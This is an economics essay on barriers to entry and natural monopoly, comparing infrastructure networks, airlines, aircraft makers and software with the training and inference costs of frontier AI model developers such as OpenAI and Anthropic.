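*What is a barrier to entry?* (McAfee, Mialon and Williams, 2004) classifies barriers in two ways to settle the debate over the definition. The first distinction is between economic and antitrust barriers. An economic barrier, which is essentially Stigler's definition, is a cost that a newcomer must incur but incumbents never did. An antitrust barrier is a cost that delays entry and so leaves society worse off than if the same entry had happened immediately. The second distinction is between primary barriers, which work by themselves, and ancillary barriers, which only strengthen others.

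On this scheme, economies of scale are an ancillary antitrust barrier. McAfee, Mialon and Williams, in their *Technical Appendix to "What Is a Barrier to Entry?"*, combine them with brand loyalty. In the salt example, a works costs $1 million a year, and a newcomer enters because its revenue would be $1.11 million. If customers would pay $10 a tonne less for an unfamiliar brand, its revenue would fall to about $710,000 and it would stay out. If the works cost almost nothing, the newcomer would enter despite the $10 discount. Loyalty can keep the newcomer out by itself, but only if it is worth $50 a tonne, so the classification treats it as a primary barrier.

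Sunk cost and uncertainty reinforce each other in a similar way. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is an even chance that the incumbent will fight, and expects to know in a year. By waiting, it gives up a year's profit but avoids the risk of losing its outlay. At even odds, it does better to wait whenever the sunk outlay is larger than a year's profit. It would have no reason to wait if it could leave when attacked and recover its outlay, or if it already knew that the incumbent would not fight.

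American courts have used both older definitions. *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (McAfee and Mialon, 2004) describes a 1984 case against the telephone company AT&T in which the court treated the need for a large capital outlay as an important barrier. Two years later, another court applied Stigler's definition to health insurance and found no barriers.

Other economists distrust the label "barrier to entry", which Carlton (2005), in *Barriers to Entry*, blames for repeatedly misleading courts and regulators. As the US Federal Trade Commission (2005) summarises his position, Stigler's definition helps to explain why high profits last in the long run, but an antitrust case should depend on how the industry will behave over the next several years. *The Impulse to Condemn the Strange* (2020) argues that calling an input a barrier settles little, and that officials need a full analysis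 of whether entry would happen. For a newcomer facing an established network, that analysis has to start with the network's physical properties.

### What pipes, tracks and wires add

The formal definition of natural monopoly does not require physical infrastructure. It depends on how much a firm spends to produce a given quantity, not on whether the money goes to iron pipes, advertising or research. Infrastructure matters because it is the usual reason a fixed cost is both large and sunk. Joskow notes that sunk capital makes up a large part of total cost in railways, electric power, telephones, gas pipelines, water and cable television. In his view, the case for regulating a natural monopoly requires long-lived sunk costs as well as substantial economies of scale.

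A water main, a railway line and a local power grid share five properties that together make entry hard. Each property can serve as a test for other assets.

1. Must a rival duplicate the asset to reach the customer? A second water company needs its own pipe to every house it serves. A second electricity supplier does not need its own wires if the law lets it use the existing ones. A second railway company may or may not need its own track, depending on whether the owner has to share. The answer therefore depends on the rules as well as the technology.

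2. Is the asset tied to a place? Nobody can dig up a water main and lay it profitably in another town. A railway company can move its locomotives to a busier route, but not its cuttings and tunnels. If business disappoints in one place, the owner cannot take the asset to where customers are.

3. Is the cost sunk? This usually follows from being tied to a place, but not always. An office building cannot move, yet another tenant can use it. Research and advertising have no location and are largely sunk. Standard equipment is also easier to resell than equipment that engineers designed for one site, and Knowledge Problem points out that the electricity industry has a long history of one-off designs.

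4. Does the asset last for decades? If it wore out in three years, the incumbent would soon have to decide whether to pay for it again and would be in much the same position as a newcomer. McAfee and Mialon use this point against Bain, arguing that economies of scale stop deterring entry once existing plants need replacing. With a main that lasts for generations, that relief comes too late to help a rival.

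5. Does the asset have spare capacity? An incumbent with room in its pipes can serve a rival's customers for little more than the cost of the water, so it can afford a long price war. When a line is full, extra traffic requires new track whoever builds it, and the incumbent loses much of its advantage.

The last test explains why hotels are not natural monopolies in large cities. A hotel cannot move, lasts for decades and is hard to use for anything else. A rival also needs its own building. But a hotel fills up after a few hundred guests, so a city with many visitors needs many hotels.

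Investors have sometimes built rival networks anyway, as the early railway companies did. Joskow describes similar contests among early electricity distributors and urban transit lines, and later among cable television companies. In these contests, which economists call wars of attrition, both sides had sunk their costs, so each could keep going as long as the price covered its running costs. The price fell, one side eventually left, and the survivor could charge a monopoly price because nobody wanted to start another price war. Such contests made people give up on competition in some networks sooner than in others. An old textbook chapter, *Public Ownership*, reports that nearly everyone had lost faith in competing water and gas companies, while some still hoped for competition in telephones and electric lighting. The chapter also emphasizes the need to extend costly plant to every point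 where there are customers.

### Lorries and mobile telephones

Road haulage differs from rail in all five respects. A haulier can start work with one lorry, which can go wherever there is freight, can be resold, wears out within years and carries one load at a time. Governments still regulated prices and entry in road haulage, although Joskow lists it among the industries that clearly did not have natural monopoly characteristics.

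Lorries need roads, which are as immovable and long-lived as railway track. But the state provides the roads and lets every haulier use them, so a new haulier does not have to build its own. On most railways, the same company has owned both the track and the trains. The track is most of the barrier to entry, because trains can move to another line or another owner.

Telephones show how a new technology can remove part of a barrier to entry. A rival to the old network had to lay a second wire to every home it wanted to serve, whereas a mobile operator can put up a mast and serve anyone within range who signs up. McNish cites cellular technology as the innovation that made local telephone poles and wires irrelevant within a few years. Customers of different mobile companies can also call one another, so a small operator's service is useful even with few subscribers. Mobile telephony is still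 not a contestable market, because masts are tied to a place and much of an operator's spending is sunk.

| Asset | Must a rival duplicate it? | Tied to a place? | Sunk? | Lasts decades? | Spare capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water main | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Railway track | Yes, unless the owner shares it | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Often |
| Local power wires | Yes, unless the owner shares them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Except at peak times |
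| Power station | No, if it can use the grid | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Varies |
| Lorry | No | No | Little | No | Little |
| Mobile mast | Partly | Yes | Partly | The mast does, its radio equipment does not | Varies |

Power stations compete with one another even though most of their cost is sunk. A new station can reach customers through the existing grid, and in a large region it meets only a small part of demand. Sunk costs deter entry most when an entrant must also duplicate infrastructure that already has enough capacity for the whole market.

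### Physical barriers and scarce inputs

Besides building a second network, a new mobile operator must obtain the right to use radio frequencies, which are in limited supply. A firm with plenty of money and engineers cannot enter without that right.

This is a scarce-input barrier, meaning that an entrant has difficulty getting something that is in short supply or under others' control. With a physical barrier, an entrant can buy all the pipe, cement and labour it needs, but the market is too small to repay the cost of a second network. In *Socialism*, the economist Ludwig von Mises made much the same distinction between monopolies that come from control of natural resources or well-placed land and the monopoly of a railway whose traffic would not support a competing line.

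An infrastructure barrier can weaken when demand grows enough to make a second railway worthwhile, or when a new technology such as the lorry reaches customers by another route. A scarce-input barrier weakens when producers make more of the input, its owner agrees to sell, or firms find a substitute. Until then, growing demand may strengthen the barrier, because more firms want the same limited supply. The policy response also differs. A second water network would waste resources, so there is a case for regulating the first. If a mine owner refuses to supply ore to new smelters, the obvious remedy is to open up the supply, since the market might support several smelters at no extra cost.

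Keppler (2009), in *Barriers to Entry*, reserves the term barrier for a unique, indivisible factor of production that gives its owner an advantage and for which no market exists. He argues that if newcomers could buy every input in whatever amounts they wanted, competition would follow. This definition usefully shifts attention from how expensive an input is to whether anyone will sell it. But it covers two problems that need different remedies. An input may not be for sale, or it may be indivisible, as when a water company cannot enter the market with a tenth of a pipe.

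### McNish's five conditions for regulation

McNish deliberately treats whether something is a natural monopoly and whether governments should regulate it as one question. He applies his test to a particular asset or service rather than a whole company, and all five conditions must be met.

The asset must first have inexhaustible economies of scale. These can come from an average cost that keeps falling or from network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it. Network effects do not count if customers of different suppliers can interact with one another, as telephone users can, or if people can easily use several services at once. Drivers and passengers can switch between the ride-hailing apps Uber and Lyft, so the two companies work almost as one network.

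McNish also requires that suppliers' products differ little, which excludes most software, and that regulators be able to separate the asset from the competitive businesses around it. He thinks that opening up the American telephone system greatly improved it, but that doing the same with the electricity grid brought periodic coordination crises and no noticeable gain. He therefore wants officials to consider the benefits of integration before they split a company.

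The monopoly must have lasted long enough for officials to be confident that it is a natural one. McNish recalls that Microsoft's hold on operating systems looked permanent in the late 1990s but weakened in the following decade. Waiting also helps officials tell whether a firm is alone because of its costs or because it has mistreated competitors, which is a matter for antitrust law. However, customers pay monopoly prices while officials wait.

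Finally, regulation must serve a compelling social purpose. Slightly cheaper soft drinks would not qualify, even if one firm made them all. McNish believes economic efficiency alone will almost never justify regulation.

None of these conditions mentions sunk cost or physical infrastructure. The requirement that a monopoly be long-lasting partly takes their place, since a firm rarely stays alone for years unless something keeps others out, but it does not identify the cause. The cause matters for McNish's leading candidate for regulation, Google's index of the web. The index covers about 45 billion pages, against 7 billion for Microsoft's Bing, which reportedly took $4.5 billion to build. He compares the index to the poles and wires that serve a home, because compiling it twice is costly and burdens websites further. But a rival index needs no second connection to each user, and search companies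 can put servers to other uses. A large part of the obstacle is that many major websites let in Google's crawler (the program that reads their pages) and block newcomers' crawlers, and a newcomer cannot offer the sites much traffic in return until it has read enough of the web to attract users. That part is a scarce-input barrier, and a rule giving new crawlers equal access would reduce it without regulating Google's prices.

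## Training as a fixed cost: the case that machine learning is a natural monopoly

A web index is expensive to build and cheap to use, and a large language model has the same kind of cost structure on a larger scale. A single model can also plan a holiday, check computer code and correct a letter, so having a separate supplier for each task would duplicate most of the training cost. If all of this is true, one developer could serve everyone more cheaply than two.

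Most of the dispute is about how large the training cost is relative to a developer's other costs, because that ratio determines how much a second developer would add to the total cost.

### How far different authors take the argument

In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), Narechania argued that particular applications, such as a program that recommends songs, seem "computationally subadditive". Training an application takes a great deal of computing but answering a query takes little, so the average computing cost per query falls as queries accumulate. He did not extend this conclusion to all applications, and thought it more plausible where network effects are strong. He also conceded that the fixed costs of software are small compared with those of a power plant and an electric grid. Rival programs therefore waste little by duplicating those costs, even in a market that is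 technically a natural monopoly.

In 2023 Vipra and Korinek applied the argument to foundation models, counting compute, datasets, talent, energy and other infrastructure as fixed costs. They wrote in a footnote that a single producer would be efficient, because several developers training large models for the same tasks duplicate costs unnecessarily, but that this producer would also have substantial market power. They thought the cost of compute was too low to deter entry for long at 2023 performance levels, and that the serious obstacle would come with larger models.

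*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024), by the RAND researchers Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, sets out five criteria for judging whether the market for pre-trained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini is a natural monopoly: a homogeneous product (one that is much the same whoever supplies it), economies of scale, economies of scope, sunk cost and network effects. Only scale and scope concern the cost comparison. Assuming a homogeneous product makes that comparison fair, while sunk cost and network effects help determine whether a second firm enters and survives. The researchers class compute, training data, and research and development as fixed costs. They treat inference as a variable cost and consider it less significant, but spending in 2025 no longer supports that judgment of its significance.

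Vipra and Korinek grew more cautious as rival firms appeared. They described a tendency towards natural monopoly in 2023 and a tendency towards concentration in a draft they presented in April 2024. By November 2024 they wrote only that economies of scale and scope may create such a tendency in the future. Over those 14 months they revised their forecast of how many firms would compete, but their description of the costs hardly changed.

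### Why a trained model fits the formula

A developer whose chips are all busy can copy its model's parameters onto more chips without training the model again. Goldstein and Salib object that a single supplier can run out of capacity, and give the example of a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Their objection does not apply to a trained model, because the file of parameters never wears out or fills up.

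Data centres count as a running cost because they fill up and developers must add more as demand grows. Another hall of chips costs roughly the same whichever developer orders it. The total cost of supplying q answers is therefore close to F + cq, where F is the cost of training and c is the cost of running the model for one answer. The water company has the same cost function. At every level of demand, two developers with identical models together cost F more than one, so the strict test for natural monopoly is met.

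Economies of scope strengthen the case for natural monopoly, because fine-tuning a model for a new field costs much less than pre-training it. Suppose pre-training costs $100 million and each of ten fields needs another $2 million of fine-tuning. One developer could cover all ten for $120 million, while ten specialists that each pre-train their own model would spend $1,020 million in total. This comparison overstates the costs of specialists that can use smaller models. A company that only wants software to sort its customers' emails does not need a model that can also check computer code, and Korinek and Vipra note that some developers compete with small models that run on laptops or phones.

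Only training has this cost advantage. If a developer publishes its model, a hundred companies can run copies of it, and the total cost of serving the public is still about F + cq. Korinek and Vipra observe that the ideal price of a trained model, from society's point of view, is zero, since the model is non-rival. Training can therefore be a natural monopoly while many companies compete to sell answers, as long as somebody is willing to pay for the training. Meta could afford to pay for Llama's training because it earns its money from advertising.

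### Training cost against the size of the market

Goldstein and Salib also argue that training costs little compared with the size of the market. They put the training cost of GPT-4 at roughly $100 million and cite speculation that GPT-5 cost closer to $1 billion. Serving ChatGPT's 900 million users costs roughly $5 billion by their estimate and brings in more than $10 billion. They conclude that fixed costs of this size do not exclude competitors.

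On their figures, one supplier spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on inference, or $6 billion in all. If a second developer trains an equivalent model and takes half the customers, total inference spending stays at $5 billion but training spending doubles, so the total rises 17% to $7 billion. A third developer raises it to $8 billion, 33% more than the single supplier spends. In general, a second identical supplier raises total cost by a percentage equal to the fixed-cost share of the single supplier's total.

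The 17% measures how much is wasted by having a second supplier, and it is consistent with subadditivity. Two suppliers would still cost more than one if training cost only $10 million. Goldstein and Salib come close to accepting this. They write that a second railway would in some sense be a loss to society even if the cost of laying track fell quickly, and that innovation in AI would outweigh the cost of duplicate investment even if AI were a natural monopoly. The title *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* is therefore stronger than the comparison can support. Their position is much like Narechania's on ordinary software, where the market might meet the definition of a natural monopoly without it mattering much.

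The same figures suggest that a second firm could survive. Revenue of $10 billion leaves $5 billion after inference costs. If prices stay the same and the firms share customers equally, five developers could each spend $1 billion on training and break even. Competition would probably push prices down, so five is an upper limit.

Korinek and Vipra reasoned that rising training costs were quickly reducing the number of firms a market of a given size can support. Spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled each year for 15 years. Goldstein and Salib's figures illustrate how higher training costs have this effect.

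| Yearly training cost per developer | Customers' payments minus inference cost | Most developers that can break even |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 billion | Five |
| $3 billion | $5 billion | One |
| $3 billion | $15 billion | Five |

The developers in the second row face what Korinek and Vipra call a growing force towards natural monopoly. Strictly speaking, all three rows describe a natural monopoly, because one developer is the cheapest supplier in each, and the rising training cost only reduces the number that can stay in business. Korinek and Vipra believe small developers had recognised this by 2024, when several of them in effect sold themselves to larger companies. Microsoft, for example, hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal.

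The third row shows that the market can support as many firms as before if demand grows as fast as the training cost. The outcome is uncertain because it depends on which grows faster, and Korinek and Vipra did not know which would. They also pointed out that the cost cannot keep tripling for long, because no industry can permanently outgrow the economy.

Falling training costs reduce the waste further. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. A model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $125 million two years later. A second supplier would then add only about 2% to the $6 billion total, but the leader would have trained a better model by that time.

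### Paying again for each generation

A frontier model may lead for only a few months, whereas a water main lasts for generations. When Korinek and Vipra surveyed the market in November 2024, each of the top four developers had released or updated its best model within the previous three months. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 seven times in less than 20 months.

The fixed cost therefore recurs every year. If a developer had to spend $1 billion on training three times a year, supplying the market would cost $8 billion a year, including inference, with one developer and $11 billion with two, or 38% more. Three full training runs a year is a high figure, since an update can build on an existing model. But if developers train more than once a year, a second developer adds more to the total cost than in Goldstein and Salib's comparison of one training run with a year of inference.

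Having to train new models repeatedly also makes a leading developer less secure than the owner of the salt works. Its model goes out of date, so every few months it has to decide whether to pay for another. By then a newcomer faces a similar bill, although the leader still has its customers, staff and experience. Anthropic does not seem to regard its position as safe. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it warns investors that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails.

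That plan could also make the leader harder to catch. Korinek and Vipra describe an intelligence feedback loop, in which the developer with the best internal model makes the fastest progress on the next one. If progress does not become much harder, that developer's lead widens with each generation, and repeated training would favour a single firm.

### What developers actually spend

Goldstein and Salib's $1 billion is a guess at the cost of training one model, and Epoch AI found that final training runs account for less than half of what developers spend on compute for research and development.

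Goldstein and Salib reply that research has to be done only once. In their view, anyone can now build a model as good as DeepSeek's V3, released in late 2024, for about $5 million, because DeepSeek has already worked out how. This is a fair point about published methods, but leading laboratories have published less since the release of ChatGPT, so a newcomer aiming at the frontier cannot count on free access to their research.

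Estimates of whole budgets give a ratio very different from one to five. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. It estimates Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research and training together and $2.7 billion for inference. Both sets of figures rest on press reports. The table treats research and training as the fixed cost that a second developer would have to repeat.

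| Case | Research and training | Inference | One supplier | Two suppliers | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib's figures | $1 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion | $7 billion | 17% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4 billion | $1.8 billion | $5.8 billion | $9.8 billion | 69% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $6.8 billion | $10.9 billion | 60% |

Both companies spent more on developing models than on running them. In estimating the cost of running GPT-5, Epoch AI similarly assumed that 40% of OpenAI's compute went to inference. A second developer with the same research budget would therefore add much more than 17%.

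The last two percentages are too high in one respect, because they cover only the customers that one company served. Two companies of Anthropic's 2025 size that shared a market equally would together spend $13.6 billion on compute. A single company that served all the customers and did the research once would spend $9.5 billion, so having two raises the cost by 43%. If a single company served ten times as many customers as Anthropic did in 2025, on the same research budget, a second developer would add only 13%. On the other hand, Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, and some of the $2.9 billion in non-compute spending would also be a fixed cost.

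The sums have grown several times over since then, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 26 October has made the company's own figures public. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 came to just under $10 billion, more than the company paid for compute in all of 2025. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. The research company Sacra calculates that Anthropic's revenue in the quarter was 1.72 times this expense, or about $17 billion. The expense also covers research and training, which would have taken about $6 billion of it if the proportions of 2025 still held.

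Revenue has grown even faster. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $1.50 on compute for every dollar of sales. In the first half of 2026 it spent 55 cents on compute and infrastructure, and in the third quarter 58 cents. The categories may not match exactly, but that would explain little of such a large drop. For Anthropic, the market grew faster than the cost of competing in it, the more favourable of the two possibilities Korinek and Vipra left open. But Anthropic is one of the most successful developers, and part of its growth may have come from taking sales from others.

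### The cost of running the model

A large inference bill makes a second supplier less wasteful, because customers' requests cost about the same to answer whichever company answers them. Epoch AI estimates that while GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, the company spent $4 billion on inference compute, $1 billion on staff and $0.5 billion on sales and marketing to run its products. These running costs also have some economies of scale, because an advertisement costs the same however many people see it and subscribe, and a large supplier may be able to keep its chips busier than a small one can.

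In the short run, however, the cost of an additional answer can rise. The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its compute and infrastructure expense fell from 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third. Sacra reports that the company mainly blamed $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than its usual supply. While compute is scarce, a rival that already has a model and some idle chips may be able to serve extra customers more cheaply. Such short-run increases are weak evidence about long-run costs, because a developer can order more capacity in advance. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

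If competition drives the price down to the running cost, no developer can recover the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this point in 2024. Many observers believed prices barely covered variable costs and compared the situation to Bertrand competition, in which firms with identical products undercut one another until the price equals marginal cost. Stiglitz's newcomer would never have entered if it expected such a price war. Developers did enter, probably because they expected larger profits later or thought their products would differ enough to avoid the harshest price competition.

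OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which takes the figures from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the *Financial Times* verified. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. A loss of this size seems consistent with prices that are too low to repay training, but it does not prove that they are. Goldstein and Salib attribute the losses of frontier developers mainly to heavy investment in research and growth, and a company whose sales are rising several-fold a year is paying today for models that it will sell to a much larger market.

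Anthropic's results support their interpretation. Mowshowitz reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. According to Sacra, the operating loss for the first nine months was $1.26 billion, less than 4% of revenue of about $33 billion. The company was therefore close to paying for its research as well as its inference, even with at least one strong competitor. It could not have done so if its prices had fallen to the running cost.

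### Whether customers want the same model

The cost comparison assumes that every customer finds one developer's answers as good as another's. Goldstein and Salib doubt this. Some people find Claude's manner less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and one model may write better code while the other sometimes solves a mathematical problem that the first cannot. Customers may be happy to pay for both indefinitely. Narechania made a similar point about song recommendations, where one program might look for similar genres and another for similar lyrics. Goldstein and Salib go further, arguing that when customers' preferences vary this much, no firm can serve the whole market, even if costs are subadditive.

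Demand for variety does not by itself justify having several firms, because one firm can sell several products. If the difference between two assistants comes from fine-tuning, a single developer can pre-train one model and fine-tune it twice. Suppose pre-training costs $1 billion and each version another $50 million. One developer can supply both versions for $1.1 billion, while two developers would spend $2.1 billion. This saving is an economy of scope, and it favours the single firm. Several firms are worth their extra cost only if they differ in ways that one company would not reproduce, for instance in their research methods or in how they treat customers' data.

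Evidence on how much the models differ is hard to interpret. Korinek and Vipra used the LMSYS leaderboard, which ranks models by having people choose the better of two answers to the same request. In November 2024, the scores implied that OpenAI's top model would beat Google's 55.3% of the time and Anthropic's 57.7% of the time. Korinek and Vipra concluded that the leading systems were close substitutes. But a nearly even score could mean either that two models answer every request about equally well or that one is clearly better at writing code and the other at writing letters. Customers would lose little from having a single model in the first case and a good deal in the second.

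Customers may also agree about which model is best. The NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, compares AI models to books and television shows. It warns that in such markets successful companies can use their resources to improve quality and drive out competitors, which may push the market towards monopoly or oligopoly. Such concentration is most plausible where everyone values the same thing, such as correct answers to hard questions, and less plausible for tone or style, on which people disagree.

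Unlike a second railway laid beside the first, a second research programme may discover something that the first one missed. Goldstein and Salib argue that even leading experts disagree about how to improve frontier models, and that the only way to find out who is right is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will be wasted. If so, part of the roughly $4 billion that a rival spends on research and training buys new knowledge and does not belong in the 60% of extra cost. Outsiders cannot easily estimate how large that part is, because it depends on how often rivals try the same things, and leading laboratories now keep much of their research secret.

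## Industries with large scale economies and no physical network

Airbus and Boeing each spend billions of dollars designing a passenger jet before they sell one. A single manufacturer would pay for the design only once, yet the two companies have competed for decades. Economists call this kind of market a natural oligopoly, meaning that its costs and demand allow only a few firms to stay in business. Such a market can also be a natural monopoly if one firm could supply it at a lower total cost than several could.

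### How many firms can recover the cost of entry

The economist John Sutton developed the standard account in his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, sets out the simplest version of Sutton's model. Customers spend a fixed total, S, on a product, whatever its price. Each firm pays a sunk cost, F, to enter and a constant running cost for each unit. The products are identical, and the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, like the salt producers in Schmalensee's model.

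With n equal firms, each has revenue of S/n. The market price leaves each firm 1/n of its revenue after running costs, or S/n², to cover its entry cost F. Firms keep entering as long as S/n² is at least F, so the market has room for √(S/F) firms, rounded down.

Suppose customers spend $13 billion a year, about OpenAI's revenue in 2025, and F is $1 billion a year. With three firms in the market, each earns $1.44 billion a year before paying F. If a fourth entered, each would earn only $0.81 billion, which is less than F, so the fourth stays out.

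| Customers' spending | Entry cost per firm | Firms that fit | Price above running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13 billion | $1 billion | Three | 50% |
| $13 billion | $100 million | Eleven | 10% |
| $52 billion | $1 billion | Seven | 17% |
| $52 billion | $4 billion | Three | 50% |

Spending has to quadruple for a market to support about twice as many firms, and if the entry cost quadruples too, the number of firms stays the same. All four markets meet the cost test for natural monopoly. In the first row, customers pay for three entry costs when one would be enough, but they avoid a monopolist's price.

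If the firms instead compete on price alone, as in Bertrand competition, neither of two firms would recover F, so only one can survive, however large the market. Sheldon notes that several firms can then coexist only if the sunk cost is exactly zero. If customers see the products as different, price competition is milder and more firms can survive. The same costs can therefore support one firm or a dozen, depending on how the firms compete.

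### When firms choose how much to spend

In the table, the entry cost is a given amount, such as the price of a factory of the smallest efficient size. Sutton calls this an exogenous sunk cost, because technology sets it. In other industries, firms can also spend on research or advertising to make customers willing to pay more. That spending is an endogenous sunk cost, because each firm chooses how much to spend.

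Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, describe what happens as such a market grows. At first, more firms enter. Once the market passes a certain size, a firm that improves its product gains enough sales to cover the expense, so its rivals have to match the improvement. As the market grows further, firms spend more on quality, and their number stops rising or even falls.

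In Sutton's model, the number of firms in a very large market depends on how steeply the cost of quality rises. If raising quality by 1% adds about γ% to a firm's sunk cost, the number n approaches the solution of

n + 1/n − 2 = γ/2

The limit is about 2.6 when γ = 2, so two firms fit, and about 6.9 when γ = 10, so six fit. It does not depend on S, the amount customers spend. A higher γ leaves room for more firms because costs rise more steeply, so a firm gains less by outspending the others.

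High concentration of this kind need not harm customers. In an example with γ = 2, Ford and Stern calculate that when the market grows to ten times the size at which firms begin investing in quality, the price rises by about 10% but quality roughly triples. Their example assumes that all customers value quality in the same way.

The escalation also requires that a better product draw customers from the whole market. Sutton's later work allows for several separate lines of research. If progress on one line wins customers from the others, the biggest spender can drive out firms that spend less. But an industry can spend heavily on research and still have many firms if its lines of research lead to products that cannot replace one another.

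Sutton tested his theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust*, found support for most of the theory's predictions. Markets with endogenous sunk costs had a higher minimum concentration, and that minimum fell more slowly as the market grew. Sheldon suggests that the theory is also a plausible explanation for concentration in genetically modified crops, but does not test this statistically. From 1998, six companies ran over 80% of the US field trials, after a wave of mergers in which large companies bought up start-ups. American biotechnology firms spent 71% of their sales revenue on research between 1996 and 2000, compared with 10.5% in pharmaceuticals.

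### Airlines, aircraft makers and software companies

Airlines, aircraft makers and software companies all have large costs that they can spread over more customers, but none has to lay a pipe or wire to each customer. The table applies the five tests of a physical barrier to the main asset in each industry.

| Asset | Must a rival duplicate it to reach customers? | Tied to a place? | Sunk? | Lasts decades? | Spare capacity? |
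|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline's aircraft | No, any aircraft can use the same airports | No | Little | Yes | Little |
| Design of a large jet | It needs its own design, but no link to each customer | No | Almost entirely | Yes | Yes, though the factory fills up |
| Packaged software | It needs its own program, but no link to each customer | No | Almost entirely | Only with updates | Yes |
| Index for web search | It needs its own index, but no link to each customer | No | Partly | No, it needs constant renewal | Yes |

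An aircraft is durable but fails every other test. US officials nevertheless regulated airlines much like public utilities, deciding which companies could fly which routes and at what fares, until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. The case for natural monopoly is strongest on a quiet route, where one aircraft a day can carry everyone and a second would fly half empty. Even there, an airline that does badly can move its aircraft elsewhere.

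The failure of Spirit Airlines shows how easily an established airline can enter a route. Spirit, an American budget carrier, stopped flying on 2 May 2026 after 34 years. *After Spirit exit, other airlines flood into its former Atlanta routes* (Hurt and Minshew, 2026) reports that by June competitors had moved onto the routes Spirit had flown from Atlanta. But passengers there still had fewer seats overall and only two ultra-low-cost airlines to choose from. The Mining Journal's *Summer travelers who relied on Spirit Airlines may struggle to find budget alternatives* (2026) quotes Spirit's lawyer apologising to travellers who could no longer afford to fly.

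Starting or expanding a whole airline is harder, largely because of scarce inputs. Spirit's leased gates in Atlanta remained tied up in its bankruptcy. Low-cost airlines have asked the US aviation regulator to help them get Spirit's slots (permissions to take off or land at a crowded airport at a set time), according to ch-aviation's *LCCs ask US FAA to facilitate access to ex-Spirit slots*. Low profits also discourage entry and expansion. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, put airlines' typical net margins at 2% to 4% of revenue, often less than investors could earn elsewhere.

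The market for large passenger aircraft is closer to Sutton's model. A manufacturer has to pay for the design and its safety certification before it knows how many jets it will sell, and an unsuccessful design is worth little to anyone else. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s, and McDonnell Douglas merged into Boeing in 1997. Newcomers have therefore tended to rely on governments willing to accept years of losses. Airbus entered in the 1970s with the backing of European governments, and the Chinese state-owned company Comac put its C919 into service in 2023. Airlines also make entry harder by preferring to keep few types of aircraft, because pilots and mechanics need separate training for each.

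Software companies, unlike aircraft makers, can supply another customer at almost no cost. Narayanan and Kapur report that companies selling software to businesses have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades. They attribute this to costless copying, a long useful life for the product and high switching costs, since customers who change supplier have to move their files and retrain their staff. Even so, in the 1990s Microsoft's Word and Excel displaced WordPerfect and Lotus 1-2-3, which had led in word processing and spreadsheets in the 1980s. Customers moved from one dominant product to another, so the number of important suppliers stayed small.

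Web search has been even more concentrated. The blogger tmychow, in *The Intelligence Consolidation*, counts only two successive monopolies, Yahoo and Google, and attributes them to habit, since most people choose one search engine and stay with it. Google won because its results were obviously better and many people already knew them from Yahoo, which had used Google's technology. In 2024 a US federal court found that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers.

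### What model developers have in common with these industries

A frontier developer's costs most resemble an aircraft maker's, but a jet can sell for decades, while a model's best months for sales soon pass. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how soon, using weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from almost every major developer.

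A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from other developers took about four fifths of the lost share, and almost none of the loss came from price competition. Spending on the marketplace grew so fast that a typical frontier model still on sale a year later earned about as many dollars as before. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that the capability a developer carries over into its next models loses only about 40% to 50% of its value each year. An established developer therefore keeps an advantage over a newcomer even after its current model is out of date.

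These results fit an endogenous sunk cost, because each developer must keep spending on quality to hold its place. Market growth provides another check. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year. With a constant entry cost, the square-root formula would allow about three and a half times as many firms, but the actual number rose much less. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on the prices of language-model services, tracks the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. The index fell from 2,290 in early 2025 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from 4.4 equal firms to 4.8. The comparison is rough, because OpenRouter grew faster than the largest developers and newcomers need time to train a model. But it suggests that the cost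 of competing rose almost as fast as the market.

The model also implies that in a market with n equal firms, a firm that just breaks even spends 1/n of its revenue on entry and quality. Anthropic came fairly close to breaking even in the third quarter of 2026. If its 2025 proportions still held, it spent about 35% of its revenue on research and training, roughly the one third that the model predicts for three equal firms.

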